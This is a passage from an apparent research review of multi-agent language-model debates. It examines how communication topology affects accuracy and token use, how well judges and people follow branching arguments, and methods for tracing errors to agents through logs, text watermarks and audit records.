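| One fixed neighbour, one changing distant agent | 77.1% | 64.7% | 42.0% | 57,520 |
| Two fresh random peers at each update | 76.9% | 65.3% | 42.0% | 57,380 |
| Switching between rules on a preset schedule | 75.7% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 57,390 |
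| Switching between rules at random | 75.9% | 63.3% | 39.3% | 57,500 |
| Switching according to uncertainty | 76.5% | 64.0% | 40.7% | 57,320 |
| Connections learned in the style of AgentPrune | 76.3% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 57,590 |

The averages span only 1.3 points, and the learned graph ties with the ring. The learned graph had the best score on MMLU-Pro but below-average scores on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. Token use was nearly identical by design: every agent had to read exactly two peers, so the learned graph couldn't save tokens by deleting connections, which is AgentPrune's main advantage. The experiment therefore tests only whether it matters which two peers an agent reads.

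The uncertainty rule uses the number

U = H / (2 log n) + c/2,

where n is the number of agents, H is the entropy of their answers (0 if they all agree) and c is the share of agents that have just changed their answers. Below 1/3 the agents use the ring, above 2/3 they read random peers, and in between they have one fixed neighbour and one changing distant agent.

This rule exerts only mild control. When eight agents split four against four and none is changing its answer, U is only 1/6, so they stay in the ring. On a question with four options, even if the agents split equally over all four, they get random peers only when at least six of the eight have just changed their answers. The rule must often have left the agents in a ring, and its average scores on GPQA-Diamond and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are the same as the ring's. It also depends only on the state of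 the whole group, so unlike PEAR, it doesn't direct confident agents' answers to unsure ones.

### What 50 questions can show

Wang and colleagues say that each figure averages five runs, but they don't give the number of questions. On most of the benchmarks, the figures look like averages of three runs of 50 questions. Five runs of 50 could only produce averages that are multiples of 0.4%, which rules out the reported 40.67%. Three runs with 20, 20 and 21 right answers would produce both that average and the reported standard deviation of 1.15. Nearly all the scores fit this pattern except those on ScienceQA, another set of science questions.

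If all five benchmarks had 50 questions each, the gap between the best and worst rules in the table would be about three questions out of 250. The standard error of each average would be about 2.3 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.9 between two rules' question-level scores, Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of about one point for the difference. An observed gap would have to be about two points to be significant at the 5% level, and a true gap would have to be about three points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On GPQA-Diamond alone, those figures rise to about six and nine points.

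Wang and colleagues measured the same rule, random peers with two updates, twice, which gives a direct check on the noise. It scored 43.3% on GPQA-Diamond in debates that ended after two updates and 48.7% when they cut longer debates short at that point. This 5.3-point difference is twice the 2.7-point range among the seven rules in the table.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these particular forms of control. It would probably have detected a gain as large as the 5.7 points by which PEAR beat random peers, but it could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

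### Stopping early saves more than choosing peers

Shortening the debate made a much larger difference to token use. Debates with random peers scored 77.3% with two updates, using 12,360 tokens per question, and 76.9% with 13 updates, using 57,380. The shorter debate produces 24 answers instead of 112, and token use falls by almost the same factor.

More elaborate stopping rules didn't improve on this. Stopping once the majority answer was stable gave 76.1% with 13,820 tokens. Also requiring low uncertainty gave 77.2% with 18,600 tokens. Both rules required the majority to stay the same through two consecutive updates, so neither could stop earlier than the fixed limit. The uncertainty rule can also end a debate in deadlock, because a steady four-to-four split counts as stable.

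A ring would also need much less computation with two updates, so the saving doesn't depend on random connections. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a ring stopped after two updates, when the choice of peers could matter most. In a ring of eight, every first answer can influence every agent by the fourth update, so by the thirteenth the topology hardly limits who can influence whom. Their tables also lack a vote on the eight first answers, so they don't show that even two updates are worth the extra computation.

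To see whether the results held for other models, they ran four of the methods with four models on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. The two-update scores come from the same debates as the 13-update scores, cut off after the second update.

| Model | Ring, 13 updates | Uncertainty rule, 13 updates | Random peers, 13 updates | Random peers, 2 updates | Tokens, random peers: 13 updates | Tokens, random peers: 2 updates |
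|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 62,900 | 13,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 62,300 | 14,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 40,600 | 11,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 33,500 | 7,700 |

In the full-length debates, neither the ring nor the uncertainty rule had a statistically clear advantage over random peers in any of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Random peers were not consistently better either. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, continuing from two updates to 13 lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell from 58.7% to 54.7%.

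GPT-4.1 is the exception, scoring 91.3% on GSM8K after two updates and 96.0% after 13. If each run had 50 questions, the longer debates got two or three more right per run, and these may have been the same questions each time. A fixed limit on updates can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, and a rule that continued only when necessary might avoid this. Wang and colleagues tested their adaptive stopping rules only with GPT-4o-mini, which did not lose accuracy under a fixed limit.

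The method of Yoa and colleagues starts a debate only if the first agent is unsure of its answer. That agent answers alone, and the program measures its confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. If these are too low, the agent consults one peer at a time until its confidence rises or it has used all the available steps. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2% on MATH-500 using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven scored 86.4% using 5,200, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8% using 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method's gain over a single agent was only 1.2 points.

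This method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is right. Among 2,000 test answers, those in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when some token fell below 0.5. Low confidence is a useful warning, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and the method never sends those answers to other agents that might correct them.

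### Identical agents have no permanent experts

Designers of learned graphs can reasonably reply to Wang and colleagues that all eight agents in each debate ran the same model, so over many questions there were no better peers for a learned graph to find. Feng and colleagues prove a general result that supports this. When agents are interchangeable, averaging a rule for choosing connections over every relabeling of the agents leaves its expected accuracy unchanged. A fixed learned graph can then improve accuracy only through its shape, which could vary little in Wang and colleagues' debates because each agent had to read exactly two peers.

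But AgentPrune's agents weren't very unequal either. They ran the same GPT-4 model and differed in the roles their prompts assigned. Zhang and colleagues found that these roles mattered less in mathematics than in coding or general knowledge. Yet AgentPrune's 5.4-point lead over ordinary debate on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was one of its largest, so differences in expertise probably don't explain that gain.

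The reply is also weaker for methods that choose peers during the debate. Copies of a model have the same average skill, but on a given question one may find the right argument while another makes a mistake. PEAR tries to exploit this difference, so such methods could still help when the agents are identical.

The closest thing to a test with unequal agents is CortexDebate. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, ran debates among five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They rated each possible sender by

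weight = credibility × reliability × difference / detachment.

Reliability is the sender's average confidence in its own answers, difference is how far the sender's text departs from the reader's, and detachment is higher for agents that have taken part less. Each agent read only the senders with at least average weight. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, this method scored 59.3%, compared with 48.7% for a ring, 47.3% for full connection and 46.0% for a vote without debate.

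A lead of more than ten points over a ring is much larger than any difference identical agents produced in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. However, the method probably did not work by finding the most capable models. Credibility is the only term based on a model's general ability, and Sun and colleagues calculate it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Under their formula, going from 7 to 9 billion parameters or doubling the training text from 8 to 16 trillion tokens each changes credibility by less than 1%, so the choice of peers must have depended almost entirely on the other terms. The main comparison also has no group that reads random peers, so some of the gain could come from changing peers between updates.

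A decisive test would use agents with known differences, such as one strong model among several weak ones, or models that are each best in a different subject. Every method would use the same number of connections, the same messages and the same final vote, and the learned graph would be trained on questions outside the test. The comparison should include random peers and the best single agent working alone, because a group that only learns to follow its strongest member could be replaced by that agent.

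A further control would be to shuffle the agents among the positions in a learned graph after training. If accuracy fell, training had identified good sources. If it stayed the same, training had found only a useful shape, which a designer could copy without any training. If two methods disagreed on 10% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between them would require about 2,000 questions for a two-point difference and about 300 for a five-point difference.

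## Whether a reader can follow a debate that branches

The choice of connections also affects anyone who reads the debate afterwards. An overseer usually gets a flat list of messages, but the reasoning in it branches. Several arguments may bear on one claim (fan-in), and one argument may bear on several claims (fan-out). *Conch* (2025), which describes a tool for visualising competitive debates, notes that even people who know debating well find it slow and tiring to piece together the clashes from a whole transcript.

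The branching appears in the argument graph, which is separate from the topology and shows which arguments support or attack which others. The topology limits this graph because an agent can respond only to what it has read. In the earlier example of six agents and two updates, the overseer has 18 answers to read in any topology, but the agents read 60 messages under full connection and 24 in a ring. An agent could be responding to any message it has read. Motger and colleagues found that agents usually exchange their answers verbatim, and a verbatim transcript doesn't mark which messages each agent responded to.

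### Scoring an argument by its links

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work out this hidden structure. They started with human debates in which annotators had marked every attack and support between arguments. They removed these links, listed the arguments as a dialogue, and asked four models to rank them from strongest to weakest. The test covered the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, and 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a site that collected arguments for and against proposals. Together these contain 325 arguments and 303 links.

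The correct ranking came from a formula called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Every argument starts at 0.5, and its final score depends on the final scores of the arguments that attack or support it. For each argument, let A be the product of (1 − score) over its attackers and S the product of (1 − score) over its supporters. The argument's score is then:

- 0.5 × A if it has only attackers;
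- 1 − 0.5 × S if it has only supporters;
- the average of these two if it has both;
- 0.5 if it has neither.

A single supporter with a score of 0.5 therefore raises an argument to 0.75, and a single attacker with that score lowers it to 0.25.

One of the DebatePedia debates shows why replies to replies matter. Its opening claim, that random breath tests deter drunk driving, has three supporters and one attacker, so counting direct replies would put it well ahead. But the attacker has a supporter, which raises its score to 0.75. Two of the claim's three supporters are themselves attacked and fall to 0.25, while the third stays at 0.5. This makes A = 0.25 and S = 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.28. The opening claim scores the average of 0.125 and 0.859, or 0.49, close to its starting score of 0.5.

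In the same debate, one of the arguments that QuAD lowers to 0.25 cites a finding by the US Centers for Disease Control that alcohol-related crashes were 20% lower in states with sobriety checkpoints. The argument loses half its score to a reply that habitual drunk drivers ignore deterrents. A careful reader might rank the argument much higher, because the reply gives no reason to doubt the figure. QuAD also counts every supporter separately. If five agents give the same argument for an answer, the answer's score rises to 0.98, even if the five are copies of one model repeating one mistake.

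### How closely the models matched the formula

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The table gives their average rank correlation with QuAD. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The last column shows how well the models rebuilt the links when they reasoned step by step with three worked examples. This score combines the share of proposed links that were right with the share of real links that the models found.

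| Debate | Arguments | Plain prompt | Step by step | Step by step, three examples | Links rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

With a plain prompt, the models' rankings bore little relation to the formula's. With the best prompt, the models ordered about 71% of pairs correctly on DebatePedia and about 60% in the two long acts. Guessing would get 50%.

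Ties account for a little of the shortfall. In the breath-test debate, four of the eight arguments tie at 0.5 because they have no attackers or supporters, but a model must still list them in some order. Even a model that made no mistakes would score about 0.9 on this debate. A more serious problem is that the experiment had no human readers, so we don't know whether a person given the same list would have done better.

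### Longer debates and shuffled ones

The models did best on the shortest act, Act 3, but three acts of one play can't show that length was the reason. DebatePedia's debates are about as short, yet when the models reasoned step by step without examples, they scored 0.32 on those debates, almost the same as their average of 0.31 over the three acts. They scored higher on DebatePedia than on the play only when the prompt included three examples, which also came from DebatePedia. Sanayei and colleagues add that some models may have been recalling text from their training data.

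The length of individual arguments mattered too. With the plain prompt, the correlation on DebatePedia was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 among the second-longest quarter. With the best prompt, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter. These figures are rough, because a quarter of a typical DebatePedia debate is only about three arguments.

Position had an effect even with the best prompt. The correlation was 0.41 among the earliest quarter of arguments and 0.72 among the next quarter. Early claims may be harder to rank because they attract more replies. In the breath-test debate, four of the seven links lead to the opening claim.

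To see how much the models relied on the order of the conversation, Sanayei and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the same arguments in five random orders consistent with the links. With the best prompt, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. But with the plain prompt, its correlation on the play rose from 0.09 to 0.11.

This result matters for simultaneous LLM debates, where answers from the same update have no natural order, so whoever prepares the transcript has to choose one. The overseer can read the updates in sequence, but the answers within each update are something like the shuffled list. A language model judge could read the transcript in several orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, it would deserve little trust.

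### Finding the links is only part of the task

The models rebuilt roughly half the links in the two long acts, and 70% in the short act and the DebatePedia debates. Some links are easy to guess. In the breath-test debate, a reader who assumed that every argument supported the opening claim would get three of the seven links right.

These debates are also simpler than a typical exchange between agents. Sanayei and colleagues' appendix shows that no argument in the data bears on more than one other, although they introduce the problem as one of both fan-in and fan-out. Each debate also has one fewer link than it has arguments, so every argument except one has exactly one target. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can follow a message that responds to five peers at once, as an agent's message may in a fully connected debate.

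Identifying the links between arguments correctly didn't guarantee a good ranking. In Act 3, GPT-4o rebuilt nine of the ten links with the best prompt, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.41 with QuAD's. A program that applied QuAD's formula to GPT-4o's own links would probably have come closer. This suggests having a model judge how each pair of arguments relates and a fixed rule combine the judgments.

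### Newer judges and fixed rules

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, tried this division of labour with newer models. They generated 300 debates, each with either 40 or 20 arguments, and had six judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rank the arguments in each. When the judges ranked the arguments directly after reading the whole debate, two judges put about two thirds of the argument pairs in the same order. Giving them an explicit definition of a strong argument raised agreement slightly in the 40-argument debates and nearly eliminated it in the 20-argument debates.

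The alternative was for each judge to score how strongly every argument attacks every other. A program then computed each argument's strength as

(1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack),

where attack adds up the scores of an argument's attackers, weighted by their own strength, and defence does the same for arguments that attack those attackers. The program repeats the calculation until the strengths settle. Two judges then agreed on about 81% of pairs. One argument about police searches ranged from 5th to 20th place when judges ranked it directly, but the formula put it first for five judges and second for the other.

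Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and they had little relation to people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. The method also becomes laborious in large debates. A debate with 18 answers has 306 ordered pairs to score, even if each answer contains only one argument, and doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the work.

The judges also disagreed about which arguments attacked each other. In one debate with 20 arguments, some judges found at least a weak attack in 50% to 65% of the pairs, and others found one in 95% or more. If each side had ten arguments, only 53% of the pairs were between opposing sides, so the second group must have found attacks between arguments on the same side.

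*ArgBench* (2026) applies 46 tests of skill with arguments to five families of language models and finds that judging an argument's quality is harder for them than finding, interpreting or writing arguments.

### Giving the judge the graph

If the links are hard to infer, supplying them might help. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested this on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of human debates, such as whether a forum post changed someone's mind or which side won in the US Supreme Court. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each debate and wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view. It could also add a second layer of arguments that supported or attacked the first, which tripled the total. The same model then judged the outcome in one of several ways.

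| What produced the verdict | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the arguments as text | 75.07% | 73.92% |
| Model also given the links, strengths and an initial estimate | 74.84% | 75.07% |
| Formula applied to the graph | 78.32% | 78.41% |

Adding the graph made almost no difference with one layer. With two layers, it helped on about 25 of the 2,186 questions, which could be chance. The text-only judge's accuracy fell slightly with the longer list, which fits the idea that longer debates are harder to follow, but this fall was just as small. The judge ran without extended reasoning, so a model that worked through the graph step by step might use it better.

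The formula was DF-QuAD, a variant of QuAD that removes an oddity in the original. Under QuAD, for example, an argument with one attacker scores 0.25, but adding a supporter with a score of zero raises it to 0.375, because the formula switches to an average. DF-QuAD leaves the score at 0.25.

With two layers, the formula beat the judge that had the graph by 3.3 points, but much of the formula's accuracy came from the initial estimate. A separate model read the debate and assigned a probability to the outcome, and that estimate alone was right 77.0% of the time. When Han and colleagues replaced it with a neutral 0.5, the formula's accuracy fell to 74.75%. The formula did combine the information better than the judge, which had the same estimate, but the graph raised accuracy only 1.4 points above the estimate alone. When the estimate was already confident, the formula introduced 33 errors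 and corrected 25.

### Maps for human readers

People may benefit more from seeing the links between arguments. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, asked about 100 students to rate the strength of arguments in sets of two to four. Some students saw only the text, and others also saw a graph showing which arguments attacked which. The graph group followed the expected principles more often on all 44 measures. For example, they rated arguments without attackers above those with attackers 73% of the time, compared with 47% for the text group.

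Sanayei and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that QuAD's principles match human judgment, but the students who saw only text, as the models did, often broke those principles. A follow-up, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, confirmed that seeing a graph helped people follow some principles but found that the benefit didn't extend to new ones. People who weren't shown a graph did better when they drew one themselves or were given a short tutorial.

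Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, ran a test closer to overseeing an AI system. They had 204 people answer puzzles using explanations written by GPT-5.4, and a third of the explanations argued for a wrong answer. Half the participants worked on verbal logic puzzles and the rest on visual patterns. Within each group, some read the explanation as organised text, and others saw the same content as a map of supporting and opposing arguments.

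On the hard verbal puzzles, the map reduced the share of people who followed a wrong explanation by 20 percentage points and raised the share who corrected it by 18. It made no reliable difference on the easy ones. On the visual puzzles, it lowered the rate of correction by 23 points, probably because it didn't show the patterns that people needed to check. Yet participants were less satisfied with the map on the verbal puzzles, where it improved their decisions, and more satisfied with it on the visual ones, where it did harm.

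The explanations came from a single model and the maps were small, but users still complained about the branching and asked for fewer boxes. In an earlier design study, one participant suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or at most 20 boxes. A debate with 18 answers would exceed 20 boxes if each answer contained two separate arguments. GPT-5.4 produced the map first and derived both formats from it, whereas mapping a real debate would require someone to identify the links.

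### Consequences for size, rounds and density

The number of agents and the number of updates together determine how much there is to follow. The best debate setting in Wunderlich and colleagues' main comparison produced only eight answers. Twelve agents with two updates write 36 answers, which is close to the length of the acts where the models struggled. Counting each answer as one argument understates the problem when agents write long answers.

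Later rounds may give a reader more text but few new ideas. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, ran eight-turn debates between agents using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. As the debates went on, new arguments became more similar to earlier ones. Part of this rise is automatic, because each new argument has more earlier ones to resemble. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful rebuttals from repetition, though a separate model tended to give lower quality ratings to debates with more similarity. An overseer still has to read each restatement to find out whether anything has changed.

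Density affects how many links the overseer must consider. At each update of a six-agent debate, there are 36 ways to pair a new answer with a previous one, counting each agent's own. An overseer who knows that the agents were in a ring can rule out half of these pairs, but can't rule out any if the agents were fully connected. Random or learned connections can be as sparse as a ring, but the overseer needs a record of who read whom at each update.

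A debate with fewer links between agents can still be hard to follow. In a ring, an objection may reach the far side only after two agents have reworded it, and agents on opposite sides may argue about the same point without knowing it. Sparsely connected groups also take longer to agree, so the reader has more open disagreements to follow. In any topology, asking agents to state which claim they are answering and whether they support or attack it would record some of the debate's structure, although agents could mislabel their replies.

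No published experiment appears to have varied a debate's topology and measured how well a judge understood the result. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses the topology to diagnose failures, but finding a faulty agent is a different task from following an argument. Researchers could test this directly by running a ring debate and a fully connected debate from the same first answers, then asking judges which objections went unanswered and why agents changed their answers. Measuring only whether judges chose the right answer wouldn't show that they had followed the debate, because they can often find that answer by counting votes.

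## Tracing an error to the agent that made it

When a debate ends in a wrong answer, an overseer may want to know which agent introduced the mistake and which agents passed it on. The topology determines how many paths the mistake could have taken. Finding the actual path depends on what the debate's operator recorded.

### Counting the routes

Suppose six agents each update their answers twice, each time rereading their own last answer and those of their neighbours. A first answer can influence a final answer only through the answers written at the first update. Each such path from a first answer to a final one is a route. The number of routes can be calculated without running an experiment.

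If an agent reads k answers at the first update, including its own, then k routes lead into the answer it writes. Connections run both ways, so k agents read that answer at the second update, and k routes lead out of it. Therefore k² routes pass through that answer, and summing k² over all agents gives the total number of routes.

| Arrangement of six agents | Sum of squares | Routes | Routes that include the busiest agent |
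|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 × 6² | 216 | 91 |
| Ring | 6 × 3² | 54 | 19 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 6² + 5 × 2² | 56 | 51 |

The hub arrangement has slightly more routes than the ring, but they are easier to inspect because nearly all of them pass through one agent. In the other five, an outer agent carries its own answer forward. A mistake can travel from one outer agent to another only through the hub's middle answer, so an overseer can read that answer to see whether the hub passed the mistake on. Because so many routes pass through the hub, it is also a point of failure. In a fully connected group, six routes lead from any first answer to any final one, each through a different agent's middle answer.

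If agents keep the full transcript, they can also read the first answers directly at the second update. This adds 36 routes under full connection, 18 in a ring and 16 around a hub.

An agent may ignore the messages it receives, so a route between two agents shows only that one could have influenced the other. To find the agent that made an error, an overseer needs evidence from the messages themselves.

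### Finding the responsible agent in a complete log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for tracing errors to agents. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them teams that answer real-world questions with tools such as web browsers. The goal is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that later steps adjusted to the correction.

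The task is hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the 126 shorter logs, which have at most ten steps.

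| Method | Agent, right answer known | Step, right answer known | Agent, right answer unknown | Step, right answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

The better figures, 35% to 54% for the agent and 13% to 26% for the step, come from runs in which GPT-4o was given the right answer to the question. An overseer often doesn't have that answer, and without it all three methods found the decisive step less often than random guessing would. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and run to as many as 130 steps. The methods found the decisive step in 3.5% to 8.8% of these logs, and in almost none of the longest ones.

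Verdicts on individual failures were therefore unreliable, but they were more useful in aggregate. When tallied across all the Magentic-One logs, each method's verdicts correctly identified the agent most often responsible. An overseer could use such a tally to find a weak agent in a team that runs many times.

Newer methods do much better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) identified the right agent in 66.7% of the 126 shorter logs and the right step in 54.0%, without access to the right answers. Most of the improvement came from using a different model, Jev, which assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. When simply given the whole log at once, Jev scored 64.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps.

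BLADE adds an audit of how agents used one another's information. Jev estimates which earlier steps each step depended on, and the program selects up to two of them. Jev then judges whether the agent used each source faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. Finally, Jev reads the whole log again with these findings and picks the decisive step.

Finding the source of a wrong answer isn't always enough to locate the error. In one failure, a program correctly reported that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program's output would lead to a correct step. In a test on four sets of failures, giving Jev only the dependencies between steps changed its step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points.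 Adding the audit findings raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set.

One of these sets comes from DyLAN, a debate-based system. BLADE identified the right agent in 59.2% of DyLAN's failures, and both the right agent and the right round in 56.6%. Reading the whole log at once gave 59.9% and 52.6%. These percentages fit a set of 152 debates, so BLADE identified the right agent in one fewer debate, but both the agent and the round in six more.

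The results for debate may be optimistic because the failures were artificial. They come from Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). With Magentic-One, BLADE found the decisive step in 80.9% of runs with an inserted error but only 31.0% of natural failures. Run length may explain part of this gap, since accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps.

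### When no single agent is to blame

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that one agent acts at a time. In a simultaneous debate, it can attribute the failure to several agents equally or to none. Suppose five agents choose between two answers by majority vote, without exchanging messages. If three are wrong, correcting any one of them would change the result, so all three made a decisive error at the same time. If four are wrong, correcting any one still leaves a wrong majority, so no agent made a decisive error.

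Real debates contain many errors that don't decide the outcome. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to label the errors in 3,211 failed debates among open models, and compared these debates with 500 successful ones. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%.

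Failed and successful debates differed much more in whether agents recovered from mistakes. Agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The first faulty argument in a failed debate may therefore be a kind of mistake that successful debates also contain, so it may be more useful for an overseer to look for agents that saw a correction and ignored it.

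*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this ambiguity with a benchmark that keeps each annotator's verdict and reasons instead of requiring them to agree on a single verdict.

### Marking each agent's text

These methods need a log that names the agents, but the names may be lost when people copy text into reports and emails. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed a way to use the text alone to identify which agent wrote each passage.

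A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and drawing one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others. The pattern depends on the preceding text, so the agent doesn't favour the same words throughout. An auditor who holds all the keys can measure how well each token fits each agent's pattern.

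A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages over a window. If x(j, a) is the fit between token j and the pattern of agent a, the score for a window of w tokens starting at token t is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of x(j, a) from j = t to j = t + w − 1.

The auditor divides the text wherever the best-matching agent changes and credits each passage to the agent that matches it best. Nian and colleagues used windows of 64 tokens. Accuracy was lower with much shorter or longer windows.

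They tested the method on groups of four to six Llama-3.1-8B agents arranged as a star (hub-and-spoke), a chain or a tree, with 484 tasks for each combination. For comparison, they asked GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 to work out from the text which passages had the same author. The table gives the share of tokens credited to the right agent.

| Agents | Random guessing | GPT-5-mini: star | GPT-5-mini: chain | GPT-5-mini: tree | Marked: star | Marked: chain | Marked: tree |
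|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

GPT-5-mini got worse as the group grew, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about the same. But neither did much better than chance, so most of the decline reflects the larger number of possible authors. With marks, accuracy stayed above 0.81. No topology was consistently easier than the others, as we'd expect, because an agent's mark is in its own words no matter who reads them. The comparison didn't include rings or fully connected groups.

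Marking has a smaller advantage, 5 to 12 percentage points, over a stronger alternative that doesn't use marks. This statistical method, which compared passages with a profile of each agent's text, scored between 0.73 and 0.77 and didn't get steadily worse with more agents.

Nian and colleagues also replaced every agent's name in Who&When logs with "Agent". Without marks, the three reading methods named the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of failures, and two of them never did. Such low accuracy was almost inevitable, because the right name no longer appeared in the log. With marks, accuracy rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%, still below the 29.1% that Zhang and colleagues give for random guessing on the shorter logs.

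The size of the drop from complete logs is also uncertain. Nian and colleagues say they used Llama-3.1-8B to judge the logs, but their unmarked scores for complete logs match Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o scores to two decimal places. If they took those scores from the earlier work, part of the drop could come from using a weaker model.

The method requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which developers who rent a model usually don't have. It also assumes that agents apply their marks honestly. Translating a text into Chinese and back lowered tracing accuracy by more than five points. Marking didn't significantly reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic or GSM8K, but the test used 100 problems from each and could have missed a loss of several points.

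Most importantly for debate, knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't show which agent influenced it. If one agent makes a mistake and a second adopts it and explains it in its own words, the explanation carries only the second agent's mark. The mark would look the same if the second agent had made the mistake independently.

Nian and colleagues recover the order in which the agents' text appears, and their reconstruction closely matches the true order. They stress that this is the order of the final text, not the communication graph. The order is even weaker evidence of influence in a simultaneous debate, where the order of answers within an update is arbitrary.

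### Recording what each agent read

An operator can avoid much of the guesswork in tracing an error by recording which messages enter each agent's context. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that an ordinary log shows what each step did but not what it relied on. They also show that one missing field can make a question impossible to settle, however many events the log contains. For example, an overseer can't tell whether an agent abandoned a right answer before or after reading an objection without knowing when the objection reached that agent.

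A full record has one entry for each time an agent reads a message, so it is much shorter for a sparse debate. Each entry should give the sender, the receiver, the update and the text exactly as it arrived, since software may shorten, summarise or reorder messages on the way. The operator can link the entries cryptographically, so changing one breaks the links after it. In a test by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

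The TraceElephant benchmark, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), includes the context that each agent saw at every step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) discards this context so that the benchmark's logs have the same form as those in Who&When.

Message records are better for ruling out the source of an error than for confirming it. If one agent's wrong answer never reached a second agent, directly or through others, the second agent didn't get the same mistake from the first. But an agent that read a wrong answer and then repeated it may not have copied it, because instances of the same model often make the same mistakes independently.

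*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a more detailed record that lists the evidence, tests and verdict for each claim. Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether this record improves decisions.

### Removing a connection to see whether it mattered

The most direct way to test for influence is to block a message and run the debate again with everything else the same, as Li and colleagues did in August 2026 to prune learned graphs. If Q(G) is the group's score with the full graph G, and Q(G − e) is its score without connection e, then

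effect of e = Q(G) − Q(G − e).

The effect is positive if the connection helped and negative if it did harm. Because a right-or-wrong score is coarse, they also ran each version five times and measured whether the final answers varied more without the connection.

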